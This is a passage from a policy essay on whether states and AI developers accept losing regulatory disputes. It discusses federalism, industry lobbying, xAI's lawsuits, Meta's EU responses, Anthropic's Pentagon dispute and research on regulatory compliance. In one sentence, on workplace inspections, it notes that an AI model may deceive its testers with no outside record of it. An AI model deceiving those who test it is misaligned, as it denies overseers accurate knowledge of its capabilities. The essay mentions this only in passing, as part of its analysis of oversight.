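AI may still be less partisan than most issues. Attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to let states oversee the industry, and the White House helped stop an AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican in a Republican state. Not every policy follows party lines. According to Grumbach, Republican and Democratic states moved in the same direction on criminal justice for decades. If AI becomes partisan, though, a state law may do less to console the national losers.

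Dawn Brancati's *Decentralization* (2006) describes a more serious danger, that regional power helps regions secede. Brancati studied 30 democracies between 1985 and 2000 and found that decentralization reduced ethnic conflict and secessionism by bringing government closer to people, but also encouraged regional parties, which increased both. These parties win votes by stressing what divides their region from the rest of the country, and in office they can pass laws that favour one group over another.

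Gordon and Landa point out that countries that already have such conflicts are also more likely to decentralize, so a simple comparison can make federalism look worse than it is. No large regional party in the United States wants to secede over AI. But Brancati's argument still applies there in a milder form, since a governor can gain support at home by fighting the federal government and may have little interest in settling the dispute.

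### What a state can offer people who lose on AI

Whether a state law can protect people whose side lost in Congress depends on the kind of harm. Suppose a parent in Sacramento worries about chatbots that manipulate children. California can regulate the chatbots that companies offer there, and the parent's child will be safer whatever other states do. State rules for employers that screen job applicants with AI work the same way. For such harms, regional authority can reduce what people lose when Congress decides against them.

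The parent may also worry that someone will use a model to shut down the power grid. California's SB 53 offers some protection, but the state can do little about a model that a foreign company lets anyone download, or about a developer that does no business there.

Small states also have less leverage over developers. Vermont has fewer people than San Francisco, so a developer could stop selling there if its rules became too strict. A cautious voter in Vermont has the same formal right to a state law as one in California but gets much less protection from it. For large risks, that voter depends mainly on the laws of bigger states, whose officials Vermonters do not elect.

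People who want laxer rules get even less from regional power. If a developer delays its release everywhere to satisfy California, Texas's freedom not to regulate does little for Texans. A system that consoles people in large states who failed to get stricter national rules could therefore give those who failed to get laxer ones a new grievance.

Regional power does less to reconcile the invented losing party if most of the harm it fears crosses borders. When regional power was worth 15 per term to the party, out of a total of 50, it accepted defeat even with no hope of winning later. Suppose regional power is instead worth only 2 and national victory 48. Over two terms, accepting defeat is then worth 4 plus 46 times the party's chance of winning the next election. Trying to seize power is still worth 10, so the party needs a chance of more than about 13 percent to accept defeat. That is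 lower than the 20 percent it needed without any regional power, but the party again depends on hope of a national victory.

Unlike that party, no American state is trying to seize national power over AI. States have responded to federal pressure with lawsuits, letters and new laws, all of which the political system allows. This is mild evidence that they are committed to that system, but Congress has not yet passed a law displacing their rules on frontier AI. Nobody knows whether a state would obey such a law fully, obey slowly or look for ways around it. Losing a law might also anger people more than never being allowed one, as New Zealand's National voters seem to have resented losing a victory they had expected.

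If people are content simply because their side won, a state law could satisfy voters without protecting them. Californians who felt safe because of SB 53 might press Congress less for rules covering developers their state could not regulate. Greater satisfaction would then be a poor reason to give states a share of oversight.

### An experiment on AI and losers' consent

An experiment could show whether people who lose a national decision want their state to protect them or only want their side to win somewhere. Researchers would ask a representative sample of Americans whether they want stricter or laxer AI rules, then tell each person that Congress had decided the other way. They would randomly assign some people to read that their state had kept the power to make its own rules and had chosen the ones they wanted, and the rest to read that their state had no such power. Half of each group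 would read about a harm that stays within the state, such as a biased hiring tool, and half about one that crosses state borders, such as an attack on the power grid.

If people mainly want protection, state power should help them accept the national decision much more when the harm is local than when it crosses borders. If they mainly want to win, it should help about equally in both cases. Another group could read that the state legislature had passed a resolution that agreed with them but had no legal force. If the resolution consoled people as much as a real law, the state's legal authority would not explain the effect.

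Satisfaction with democracy would be a poor measure on its own, because a committed loser might be furious with Congress and still oppose defying the law. The researchers should also ask people whether Congress had the right to decide, whether the state should obey while challenging the law in court, and whether state officials should refuse to obey if the courts upheld it. They could then give people a small sum and let them donate it to a group that lobbies Congress, to one that urges states to defy the law, or to neither.

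The experiment would have to be large. Suppose state power raises acceptance by half a point more on a 0-to-10 scale when the harm is local than when it crosses borders. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, researchers would need about 800 people in each of the four main groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The larger experiment by VanDusky-Allen and Utych had 886 people in total.

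Even a large experiment would measure only what people say about an imagined defeat. If Congress passes a law that displaces state rules, researchers could interview the same people before and after the change, both in states that lose a frontier AI law and in states that never had one. State officials would need a separate study, because a governor might gain votes, money or national fame by defying Congress even if most of the state's voters would rather obey.

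## How AI developers differ from voters

Research on losers' consent covers people who each had one vote and lost. A frontier developer that loses a decision can sue, fund an election campaign against the officials responsible, or withhold its products or information the regulator needs. Nobody appears to have published a study of losers' consent among AI developers, and the usual method would not suit them because an average over five or six companies means very little. The best evidence available is developers' behavior after past losses and research on other regulated businesses.

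### A few companies and millions of voters

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups often beat large ones in politics. Suppose that a strict AI rule is worth $10 to each of 100 million people, or $1 billion in all, and would cost five developers $100 million each. Anyone who gives $10 to a campaign for the rule makes no noticeable difference to its chances, and would benefit from the rule without giving, so most people give nothing. One developer could spend $20 million to defeat the rule and, if that worked, come out $80 million ahead, even if the other four spent nothing. So only the developers have much reason to pay for a campaign, even though the rule would do twice as much good as harm.

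Voting partly gets around this problem because it takes so little effort. Between elections, the small groups have the advantage. In *The New AI Policy Frontier*, Leicht describes a debate in which marginal interest groups mostly negotiate with each other while many people don't care much.

Fundraising for the 2026 elections only partly fits Olson's theory. Leading the Future, a political committee that favors light national rules over state ones, raised about $125 million in 2025. Its main backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Voters who disliked the act could vote against Bores only if they lived in the Manhattan district where he was running, but a donor in California could pay for advertisements there.

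But developers were on both sides. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour stronger safeguards. Olson's theory explains why a few companies will pay to influence a decision, but it doesn't imply that they want the same outcome. They cooperate more easily when a government action against one could set a precedent for the rest. In April 2026, for example, industry trade associations filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its court case against the Pentagon.

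### A limit on one company or on all of them

When a party loses an election, its voters all lose together. A developer may care less about what a rule makes it do than about whether its rivals have to do the same. Suppose a three-month delay costs Larkfield, the invented company, $50 million in sales if every developer has to wait. If its rivals don't have to wait and take its customers, it loses another $300 million. Larkfield waits three months in either case, but it might accept a delay that applies to every developer and fight hard against one that applies only to itself.

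This may help explain why the leaders of rival companies called for restraint in September 2026. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging slower development of AI capabilities. WLRN reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. President Trump was suspicious and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

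The calls are evidence against treating developers as natural opponents of limits. The four may have been afraid of what they were building. But a limit on everyone would also protect companies that are already ahead, and agreeing with an essay doesn't commit them to anything. Eight days earlier, xAI had appealed against a judge's refusal to block an AI law in Minnesota. Someone can consistently want all developers to slow down and still object to one state's rule about images, so general support for restraint is a poor guide to how a company will react to a particular restriction.

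Several people at a company can also speak or spend money, on its behalf or their own. OpenAI's chief executive called for a slower pace while its president was a major donor to a committee that wanted lighter rules. A regulator that has won over one executive cannot assume the company consents.

Rivalry makes developers more willing to accept a common limit, but it also increases what each could gain by breaking it. If all the other developers wait and Larkfield secretly goes ahead, it avoids the $50 million loss and might take $300 million in business from its rivals, a total gain of $350 million. No voter could gain this much by being the only one to ignore an election result. If the regulator has a 20 percent chance of catching Larkfield, and Larkfield would keep the new customers even if caught, only a penalty above $1.75 billion would deter it. California's maximum is $1 million per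 violation. The EU's maximum, 3 percent of turnover, would be high enough only for a company with turnover above about $58 billion.

### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond to an organization that is getting worse. They can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Easy exit can weaken voice. Hirschman thought Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries because the customers who would have complained loudest had already moved their goods to the road. Loyalty makes people stay longer and try to improve things.

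Most voters could exit only by emigrating, so voice is all they have. A developer can leave one market and stay in the others. In 2024 Meta announced that it would withhold from the EU a new Llama model that could interpret images as well as text, because European regulation was too unpredictable. Meta could reverse that decision at any time, while emigration is much harder to undo. Hirschman also pointed out that the possibility of exit can make voice more effective, and a regulator may well listen more carefully to a company that could stop selling there.

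Exit is difficult even for a large company. The EU is too large a source of revenue to give up lightly, and an American developer that left the United States would have to move staff and data centres and could still face export controls. Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026 because the government forced it to, so the withdrawal was not an exit in Hirschman's sense.

A company may not need to threaten a government to influence its rules. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business has a privileged position because governments rely on it for jobs, investment and growth. Officials who fear being blamed for a weak economy will avoid rules that might discourage investment, even if no one lobbies them.

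Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024 despite "reservations" about its effect on innovation. Five other prominent Democrats from the state, including its attorney general, later pressed the legislature to delay it. xAI quoted their concerns in its complaint when it sued Colorado in April 2026, according to KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026), so the attorney general had to defend the law against some objections he had raised himself.

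Lindblom was writing about business as a whole, and a government can do without one company more easily than without an industry. In April 2026, a federal appeals court declined to suspend the Pentagon's action against Anthropic while it considered the case. The judges weighed the military's access to AI during a war against what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", a phrase quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

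### How Meta and xAI responded to the EU

When the EU published its code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, Meta refused to sign it. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Euronews (2025) reported. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed all of it, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright.

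Neither company broke a rule by doing this, because the code is voluntary. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a developer that does not sign must demonstrate compliance by other means. The companies that did sign had something to gain, since observers expected them to get lighter scrutiny and smaller fines (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). The decision to sign or, like Meta, to refuse is therefore poor evidence of whether a company accepts the EU's authority or will obey it.

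xAI's partial signature also suggests how closely a company can calculate its position. A voter has to take or leave a whole party programme and may badly misjudge how many people agree with it, as supporters of losing parties did in Egypt and Tunisia. xAI could have lawyers estimate the cost of each chapter before it chose. A company that foresees defeat may be less shocked by it, which should make for calmer losers, but it also has time to prepare a way around the decision.

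Meta's response to a different European case is an example of such a workaround. In October 2025 Meta changed its rules, shutting rival AI assistants out of WhatsApp, and the European Commission opened a competition investigation. In March 2026 Meta replaced the ban with a fee. The Commission's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, said that a fee with a similar effect to the ban did not change the Commission's preliminary view, according to AFP's *EU rejects Meta's pay-for-access remedy in WhatsApp AI chatbots probe* (2026).

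The Commission then gave Meta five working days to restore the old terms of access or face a fine of up to 10 percent of its turnover. TRT Haber's *Avrupa Birliği'nden Meta'ya WhatsApp kararı* reports that Meta accused the Commission of overreach and said it would challenge the order. The order can last up to three years while the investigation continues, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

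The fee was easy to judge because rivals knew what Meta was charging them and could complain. If a regulator objected to a developer's safety test and the developer replaced it with one just as weak, rivals might not know enough to object.

### Suing after losing

A voter whose party loses a fair election has no grounds to sue, but an AI developer that loses in a legislature can often challenge the result in court. xAI has done this in three states.

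xAI's complaint against Colorado made four constitutional arguments, according to Cahill (2026) in *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*. Two were that the state was forcing xAI to alter its chatbot, Grok, to fit Colorado's views on contested subjects, and that the law reached work done entirely outside Colorado, where xAI has no offices. Later in April, xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado jointly asked the judge to pause the case because legislators might rewrite the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. Legislators rewrote it in May, which freed xAI from the law it had challenged, though the company had not won a ruling.

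xAI has been less successful in the other two states. In California it is still fighting the law on disclosing training data. xAI argues that having to publish even a general account of the data amounts to "compelled speech", according to IBTimes UK's *'Strains Credulity'*. The appeal judges seemed sceptical at a hearing on November 18, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports. They had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

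Minnesota has banned "nudification" tools, which add realistic intimate body parts to pictures of people, and set a penalty of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, five days before the ban took effect. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the judge refused to block the law mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after it passed to sue. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that he also found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state.

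Lawsuits are a form of voice and can protect everyone from an unlawful rule. A company that sues, loses and obeys is behaving as a committed loser should. But a rich company can afford to sue every state whose laws it dislikes, and each state has to pay for its own defence. A small state might drop a good law to avoid the expense, and the company would then win without persuading voters or judges.

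### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The fullest record of how a developer responds to defeat comes from a dispute in which the company wanted limits on AI and the government did not. According to Dayanc's *US judge rules Trump administration's blacklisting of Anthropic illegal* (2026), Anthropic had a $200 million contract to supply AI for classified systems. The terms forbade using Anthropic's model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026, according to the court record recounted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused.

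President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk to national security, though the government could have cancelled the contract and bought from someone else. Defence contractors were to stop doing business with Anthropic even on work unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

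The Pentagon's side has a serious argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But if a supplier of essential military software keeps control over lawful uses of it, commanders cannot be sure that the software will work when they need it. MeriTalk reports that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

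Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws, and it got opposite results:

| | Federal court in California, August 27 | Appeals court in Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Anthropic won | Anthropic lost, 2–1 |
| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No, under the narrower law | Yes, under a broader law that requires no bad motive |
| Did the government retaliate for its public criticism? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
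| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No | Yes, because urgency justified hearing it afterwards |

The Californian judge, Rita Lin, found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). The majority in Washington thought the company's ability to shape Claude through training was enough to make it a risk, however good its intentions. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop deceptive sabotage, which is quite different from a contractor openly enforcing its restrictions. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the majority's reasoning could apply far beyond AI, for example to a cloud provider that says it will cut off customers who do not pay.

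On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

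Anthropic has acted like a committed loser, arguing its case in court while still discussing possible work with the government on its newer model, Mythos, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*. But it could hardly have done otherwise, since a company cannot secretly keep selling to a customer that has stopped buying. An order to pause a training run would be a harder test, because the developer could pretend to obey.

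### What the regulator has to learn from the company

A government can count votes without knowing anything about the voters, but to oversee a model it needs information from the developer, which may be the party that has just lost. The Pentagon's case first rested on the claim that Anthropic kept a back door into its models after delivery. The government later dropped this claim, and Lin found it undisputed that no such access existed. Officials had based a severe penalty on a technical belief they could not defend about a product their own department was using.

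Anthropic had good reason to correct that mistake, but a developer has no such reason when a mistake is in its favour, such as when a regulator underestimates a model's capabilities. xAI's case in California is about whether a state can make companies disclose even an outline of their training data. If courts decide that such laws violate free speech, regulators will depend more on what developers choose to tell them, and each defeat could lead a developer to tell them less.

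### No date for the next contest

A party that loses an election usually knows when the next one is, but a developer that loses a dispute with the government has no such date unless a law sets one. The original FRONTIER Act would have set one by limiting emergency suspensions to 90 days. By contrast, Bot Mutiny cites a report that the Pentagon's label will stay on Anthropic indefinitely and that appeals could take years.

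A party that loses an election can usually compete in the next one, but an AI developer might think that a single delay will decide everything. Suppose Larkfield believes that whichever company first automates AI research will stay ahead for good. The hypothetical losing party would accept defeat only if it had a better than 20 percent chance of winning next time. Larkfield thinks its own chance will be close to zero if it obeys an order to delay, so by the same calculation it would refuse.

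In ordinary times, there is more reason to expect commitment from developers than from voters. Developers deal with the regulator over every new model, far more often than voters go to the polls, and a company that expects to submit ten more models has reason to protect its reputation for honesty. This is probably the best reason to expect commitment from developers, but it is weakest for the most important models, because a large enough gain from one model could outweigh the value of a good reputation for the next ten.

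### Whether fair treatment makes companies comply

Regulators might keep developers committed by treating them fairly, even when ruling against them. The best-known evidence comes from Australian nursing homes. Around 1990, the criminologist John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai interviewed 410 managers of homes that government inspectors had recently visited. They then checked how well the homes complied with the same standards at the next inspection, up to about two years later.

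*Trust and Compliance* (1994) reported that nursing homes improved more if their managers felt the inspectors had trusted them. *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (1994) compared styles of inspection. Compliance improved by about two-fifths after visits from inspectors who disapproved openly of violations but treated staff with respect. It worsened by about as much after visits from inspectors who humiliated people, and also worsened where inspectors were merely tolerant.

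The evidence on fair procedure itself was weaker. In *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance* (1996), Makkai and Braithwaite separated fair procedure into parts, such as whether inspectors were consistent and whether managers could influence the process. Most of these did not predict later compliance.

Inspectors were not assigned to nursing homes at random, so they may have treated some homes with more respect because those homes were already trying to improve. A nursing home is also small enough that a manager who feels respected can often fix the problem personally. At a frontier AI developer, the head of safety might come to trust the regulator while the chief executive worries about a rival's next release.

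In *Testing Responsive Regulation in Regulatory Enforcement* (2009), Vibeke Nielsen and Christine Parker used a survey of 999 large Australian businesses to examine how the national competition and consumer regulator had treated them. Companies that the regulator had treated in a more conciliatory, problem-solving way had better attitudes towards compliance but did not comply more. When the regulator instead rewarded cooperation with leniency and met resistance with firmness, behaviour improved slightly, but attitudes did not improve. The survey relied on companies' own accounts of their compliance, so it may have missed violations they wanted to hide.

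Inspections can also work regardless of what companies think of them. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 Californian workplaces that the state had inspected at random with 409 similar workplaces it had not inspected. The inspected workplaces had 9.4 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower injury costs. The researchers could measure this because injured workers file insurance claims, but when an AI model deceives its testers, there is no comparable record outside the company.

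These studies give reason to expect that fair treatment will help with routine duties, such as meeting reporting deadlines, where a developer gains little by breaking the rules. They give no reason to expect that it will restrain a company that could gain a decisive lead. Respect may be more useful for getting information, though none of the three teams tested this. An engineer who trusts an inspector might mention a worrying result that no law requires the company to report.

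### Whose consent matters

Developers' contentment would not have the same moral weight as that of winning voters, even if they were equally content. On a common view of democracy, people bound by a law have an equal claim to a say in it. People who accept losing a fair vote recognize that their opponents' votes counted as much as their own, and this is part of what entitles the winners to govern. A company has no such claim of its own. Its owners, employees and customers can already vote as citizens, so if a law also required the company's agreement, some of them would in effect count twice.

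Some of the people who own or work for AI companies are foreigners in the places that regulate them. Few of Meta's shareholders and engineers can vote in the EU, for example, but EU law binds the company. They can object that they have no say over rules that cost them money. However, Meta chooses to do business in Europe and can stop, while most Europeans cannot avoid being affected by its products.

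Developers also hold power over other people, as well as being subject to it. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that private companies govern people when their systems determine, for example, which information reaches them. Such power needs fair procedures and proper authority, and the people subject to it must be able to check that these requirements are met. On this view, a developer must justify its own power to the public before the question of whether it accepts the regulator's power arises. Oversight may be part of what makes the developer's power acceptable.

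Under this argument, companies are still entitled to notice, reasons, a hearing and an appeal, which protect the people behind them and expose officials' mistakes. Lin ruled against the government partly because it had given Anthropic no hearing before punishing it. A developer's objection can also be good evidence that a rule will fail, since the developer may know things the regulator doesn't. The regulator should therefore listen, but can still decide against the company.

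If a firm's assent has mainly practical value, a government can weigh the money it saves against the harm of any concession made to win it. Suppose that enforcing a rule costs $100 million a year against an unwilling developer and $40 million against a willing one. The government could weaken the rule to win the developer over as long as this did less than $60 million of harm to the public a year. A concession that did $200 million of harm a year would not be worth making, however cooperative the developer became. This calculation would be inappropriate for voters, because a government would owe a minority a vote even if ruling without its consent were cheaper.

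Polls suggest that oversight that satisfies developers may not satisfy the public. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) reports that nearly eight in ten Americans think it is urgent for the government to regulate AI. In one survey it cites, Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or the industry to deal with safeguards. Giving a company's own safety committee the final decision on releases might keep the company committed, but the public trusts the industry less than outside experts. The public might also have less trust in auditors whom the companies choose and pay, even if those auditors were technically independent.

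The public also has doubts about handing the task to Washington. A 2025 Pew Research Center survey found that 44 percent of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI effectively and 47 percent did not. In the survey that Rose cites, Democrats and independents trusted the federal government significantly less on AI, and Rose attributes this to Republican control of the government. Their trust may therefore return when control changes hands, and Republicans' trust may fall. Developers look for rules that will stay the same for their next several models, while many voters may judge an overseer by which party currently controls it.

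## Whether regional regulators weaken or strengthen oversight

A developer that dislikes one state's rules might look for a state with laxer ones. If every state wants the developer's jobs and taxes, each has a reason to make its rules a little laxer than the others', until all the rules are laxer than any state would like. Opponents of regional power call this a race to the bottom. Supporters expect the opposite when one strict state has so many customers that companies would lose too many sales by leaving, and so follow its rules everywhere. The political scientist David Vogel named this the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995), after the state's car standards.

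Whether a state weakens or strengthens oversight depends partly on what it regulates. Suppose Larkfield, the invented company, makes $200 million a year from Californian customers, and a new safety rule would cost it $30 million a year. If the rule covers every model sold in California, Larkfield can escape it only by giving up the $200 million, so it complies. If the rule covers only models trained in California, Larkfield can keep its customers and move its training to Nevada for a one-time cost of $50 million, which it recovers in less than two years. The Californian cap on recursive self-improvement proposed in Governor Newsom's November recommendations would restrict research inside laboratories, which is easier to move than customers are.

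### Whether states race at all

The law professor Peter Swire argued that competition among states would go badly wrong if the federal government repealed its minimum environmental standards. But a regulatory race occurs only if companies move because of differences in regulation and governments set their rules to attract or keep them. Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016), in *Regulatory Races*, reviewed research on labour, environmental, corporate and banking rules and found that both conditions rarely hold.

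Studies disagree about how competition between states affects their enforcement of federal pollution rules. In a race to the bottom, a state would relax its enforcement when its rivals are laxer but not tighten it when they are stricter. David Konisky looked for this pattern in air, water and hazardous waste enforcement from 1985 to 2000. According to the abstract, as quoted by Good Authority, states reacted to the states they competed with for investment, but did not follow this pattern. In an earlier doctoral thesis, Konisky had found that competition led some states to weaken their efforts and others to strengthen them.

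More recently, Konisky and Woods, in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, examined 35 years of enforcement of surface mining and air pollution rules and did find the lopsided pattern. For mining, it was stronger under Republican presidents, perhaps because states expected less interference from Washington. The newer study covers a longer period, but the kinds of pollution in the two studies only partly overlap, so it weakens the earlier result without overturning it.

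California's record on AI is ambiguous. In September 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than the SB 53 that became law a year later. He began his veto message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, which suggests that the local economy mattered. But his main objection was that the bill singled out the largest models without considering whether people used a model for anything risky.

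### Banks that two governments examine in turn

State and federal regulators are hard to compare when companies can choose between them, because a bank that expects trouble may pick the regulator it thinks will be lenient. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the federal Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007 after its previous regulators, also federal, became more critical of its lending.

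*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compares the ratings that state and federal supervisors gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010. Since the mid-1990s, the two have taken turns examining many state-chartered banks, every 12 or 18 months. The bank does not choose whose turn it is, so on average both should find it in the same condition. Each examination ends in a rating from 1 (best) to 5, which affects what the bank pays for deposit insurance.

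| Rating changes | Made by federal supervisors | Made by state supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3, 4 or 5 | 69% | 31% |
| Upgrades | 45% | 55% |

Moving from a state to a federal supervisor worsened a bank's rating by about a third of the standard deviation of that bank's own ratings. Under federal supervisors, banks also held more capital and reported more bad loans and lower profits, but their lending grew just as fast.

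Tougher supervision is not necessarily better, so Agarwal and colleagues checked what happened to the banks afterwards. The gap between federal and state ratings was wider in states where more banks failed. A bank with a gap one standard deviation wider was 40 percent more likely to get into severe difficulty later. The researchers accept that this does not prove that leniency caused the trouble, and that an economy with no bank failures might be taking too few risks.

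State supervisors were most lenient where the local economy was weak, and unemployment had the largest effect. They were also more lenient where they had less money and fewer skilled staff. The researchers found no support for the idea that supervisors were lenient with banks in the hope of working for them later.

CSBS (2012), the association of state bank supervisors, objected to an early draft, arguing that state examiners understand local conditions and that state and federal examiners discuss their findings and often agree on a rating. This makes it harder to attribute a rating to either regulator. But coordination should make the ratings more alike, so it is a poor explanation for why they differ.

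The association also objected that federal regulators had been lenient towards the very largest banks, which matters more for AI. None of the banks that received the most taxpayer help had ever been on the official list of problem banks. When officials met in November 2008 to discuss rescuing Citigroup, its liquidity still had a middling rating of 3, although its regulator was close to closing its national banks for lack of cash. The rotation study could not test for this leniency because it covered mostly small banks. Those outside the Federal Reserve System had average assets of $95 million in 1996. A frontier developer is more like Citigroup than a small-town bank, so the study is weak evidence that Washington would be tougher than California on OpenAI. The study also left out banks with poor ratings, though Amit Seru, who co-wrote the study, said in American Banker's *Are State Regulators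 Too Lax?* that including them did not change the results.

Before the rotation began, federal and state regulators both examined the banks in every period. Once they began taking turns, the banks' ratings improved compared with those of similar banks that only federal agencies supervised, and the banks held slightly less equity. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that supervision became more lenient when the tougher examiner came only every other time. They assume that this examiner had prevailed when both were present.

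If they are right, the danger comes from letting a state examination replace a federal one. None of the federal AI bills of December 2026 would do this. A law that excused developers from federal testing because they had passed a state audit would be much closer to the rotation used for banks.

### Investment advisers who changed regulators

In 2012, a change in American financial law moved investment advisers managing between $25 million and $100 million from the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to state regulators, without changing the rules they had to follow. Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar (2019), in *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?*, compared these advisers with larger ones that stayed with the SEC. Client complaints against the advisers that moved rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year relative to the others, or 30 to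 40 percent of the usual rate.

Complaints rose most where the state regulator had the fewest resources and where advisers were farthest from its office. This suggests that advisers behaved worse because they were supervised less closely, not that state regulators were better at encouraging clients to come forward. The researchers call the size of the effect only suggestive, since the SEC's workload changed at the same time.

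Strict federal enforcement can also send the worst offenders to weaker regulators. Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson warn in *Regulatory Arbitrage and the Persistence of Financial Misconduct* that federal discipline may push bad financial advisers into selling insurance, which the states regulate. More than one in ten of the state legislators who oversee insurance sell it or used to. Frontier AI developers cannot escape notice as easily, because a regulator can keep a list of five or six companies. The advisers numbered in the thousands, and most had clients who could not judge their work.

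### Pollution that flows across a border

None of the financial studies shows whether a state protects its own residents better than those of neighbouring states, but this can be tested with rivers. The US Clean Water Act sets national standards for the permits that limit what factories and sewage works may discharge, though a state can apply to issue and enforce those permits itself. States took over permitting in different years, and seven had not done so by 1995.

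*Transboundary spillovers and decentralization of environmental policies* (Sigman, 2005) used measurements from 501 river stations between 1973 and 1995. After a state took over issuing its permits, water quality just downstream of its border was about 4 percent worse on an index of five common pollutants. Quality inside the state did not clearly change. This is consistent with states protecting their own residents and being careless about everyone else.

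But the result is fragile. When Sigman used averages for the whole year instead of the summer, the effect halved and was no longer statistically significant. If states were relaxing permits near their borders, the water just upstream of a border should also have become dirtier, but there was no sign that it had. Sigman also estimated a small environmental cost to people downstream, $17 million in 1983, compared with a later estimate of $11 billion a year for the benefits of the whole act.

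A later study, *Enforcing the Clean Water Act* (Grooms 2015), found that handing permitting over to states had little overall effect on how often facilities broke the rules. But in states with a long history of corruption, recorded violations fell sharply compared with other states. Facilities there may have become cleaner, or officials may have stopped recording violations.

A national minimum did not prevent these problems, because states could apply it laxly. Permits for similar sewage works differed enormously in what they allowed. When Arkansas refused to impose federal limits on its municipal sewage, the regional office of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) called taking the programme back "an unrealistic option" (quoted in Sigman). The states' authority was formally delegated, but the federal government could hardly revoke it. In a survey for the *Stanford Law Review*, Wu found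 that 34 of the 47 states that issue their own permits lack some of the felony penalties that federal law requires, even though the EPA had approved their programmes.

California gets many of the jobs and taxes that AI developers bring, while a dangerous model could harm people anywhere. Suppose a precaution would cost the state $100 million in lost business and prevent $450 million of expected harm, spread evenly across the American population. Californians, who are about a ninth of that population, would avoid only $50 million of harm. If the state considered only its own lost business and the harm its residents would avoid, it would reject the precaution, even though the country would gain $350 million overall.

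River pollution weakens with distance, but a model can do as much damage in Maine as in San Francisco, so Sigman's 4 percent could understate the problem for AI. On the other hand, Californians are exposed to the same models as everyone else, which gives California more reason to be careful than a state whose pollution all flows downstream to its neighbours.

Sigman did not conclude that the federal government should take over. Local control might be worth more than $17 million a year, and some free riding could even be beneficial if the national rules were too strict. In *Decentralization and Environmental Quality*, Sigman (2007) also found that pollution varies more between regions in federal countries, which fits the view that regional governments adapt policy to local conditions. That is a real advantage in regulating rivers, but AI regulators have few local conditions to adapt to when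 every state gets the same model.

### California's cars

California adopted the first US limits on car exhaust in the 1960s because of the smog in Los Angeles. Since 1967 it has been able to seek a federal waiver to set its own standards, and since 1977 other states have been able to copy them. Because those states had to choose between the federal and Californian standards, carmakers faced at most two sets of rules. In 1990 Congress tightened the national limits to roughly California's level and let the state go further again.

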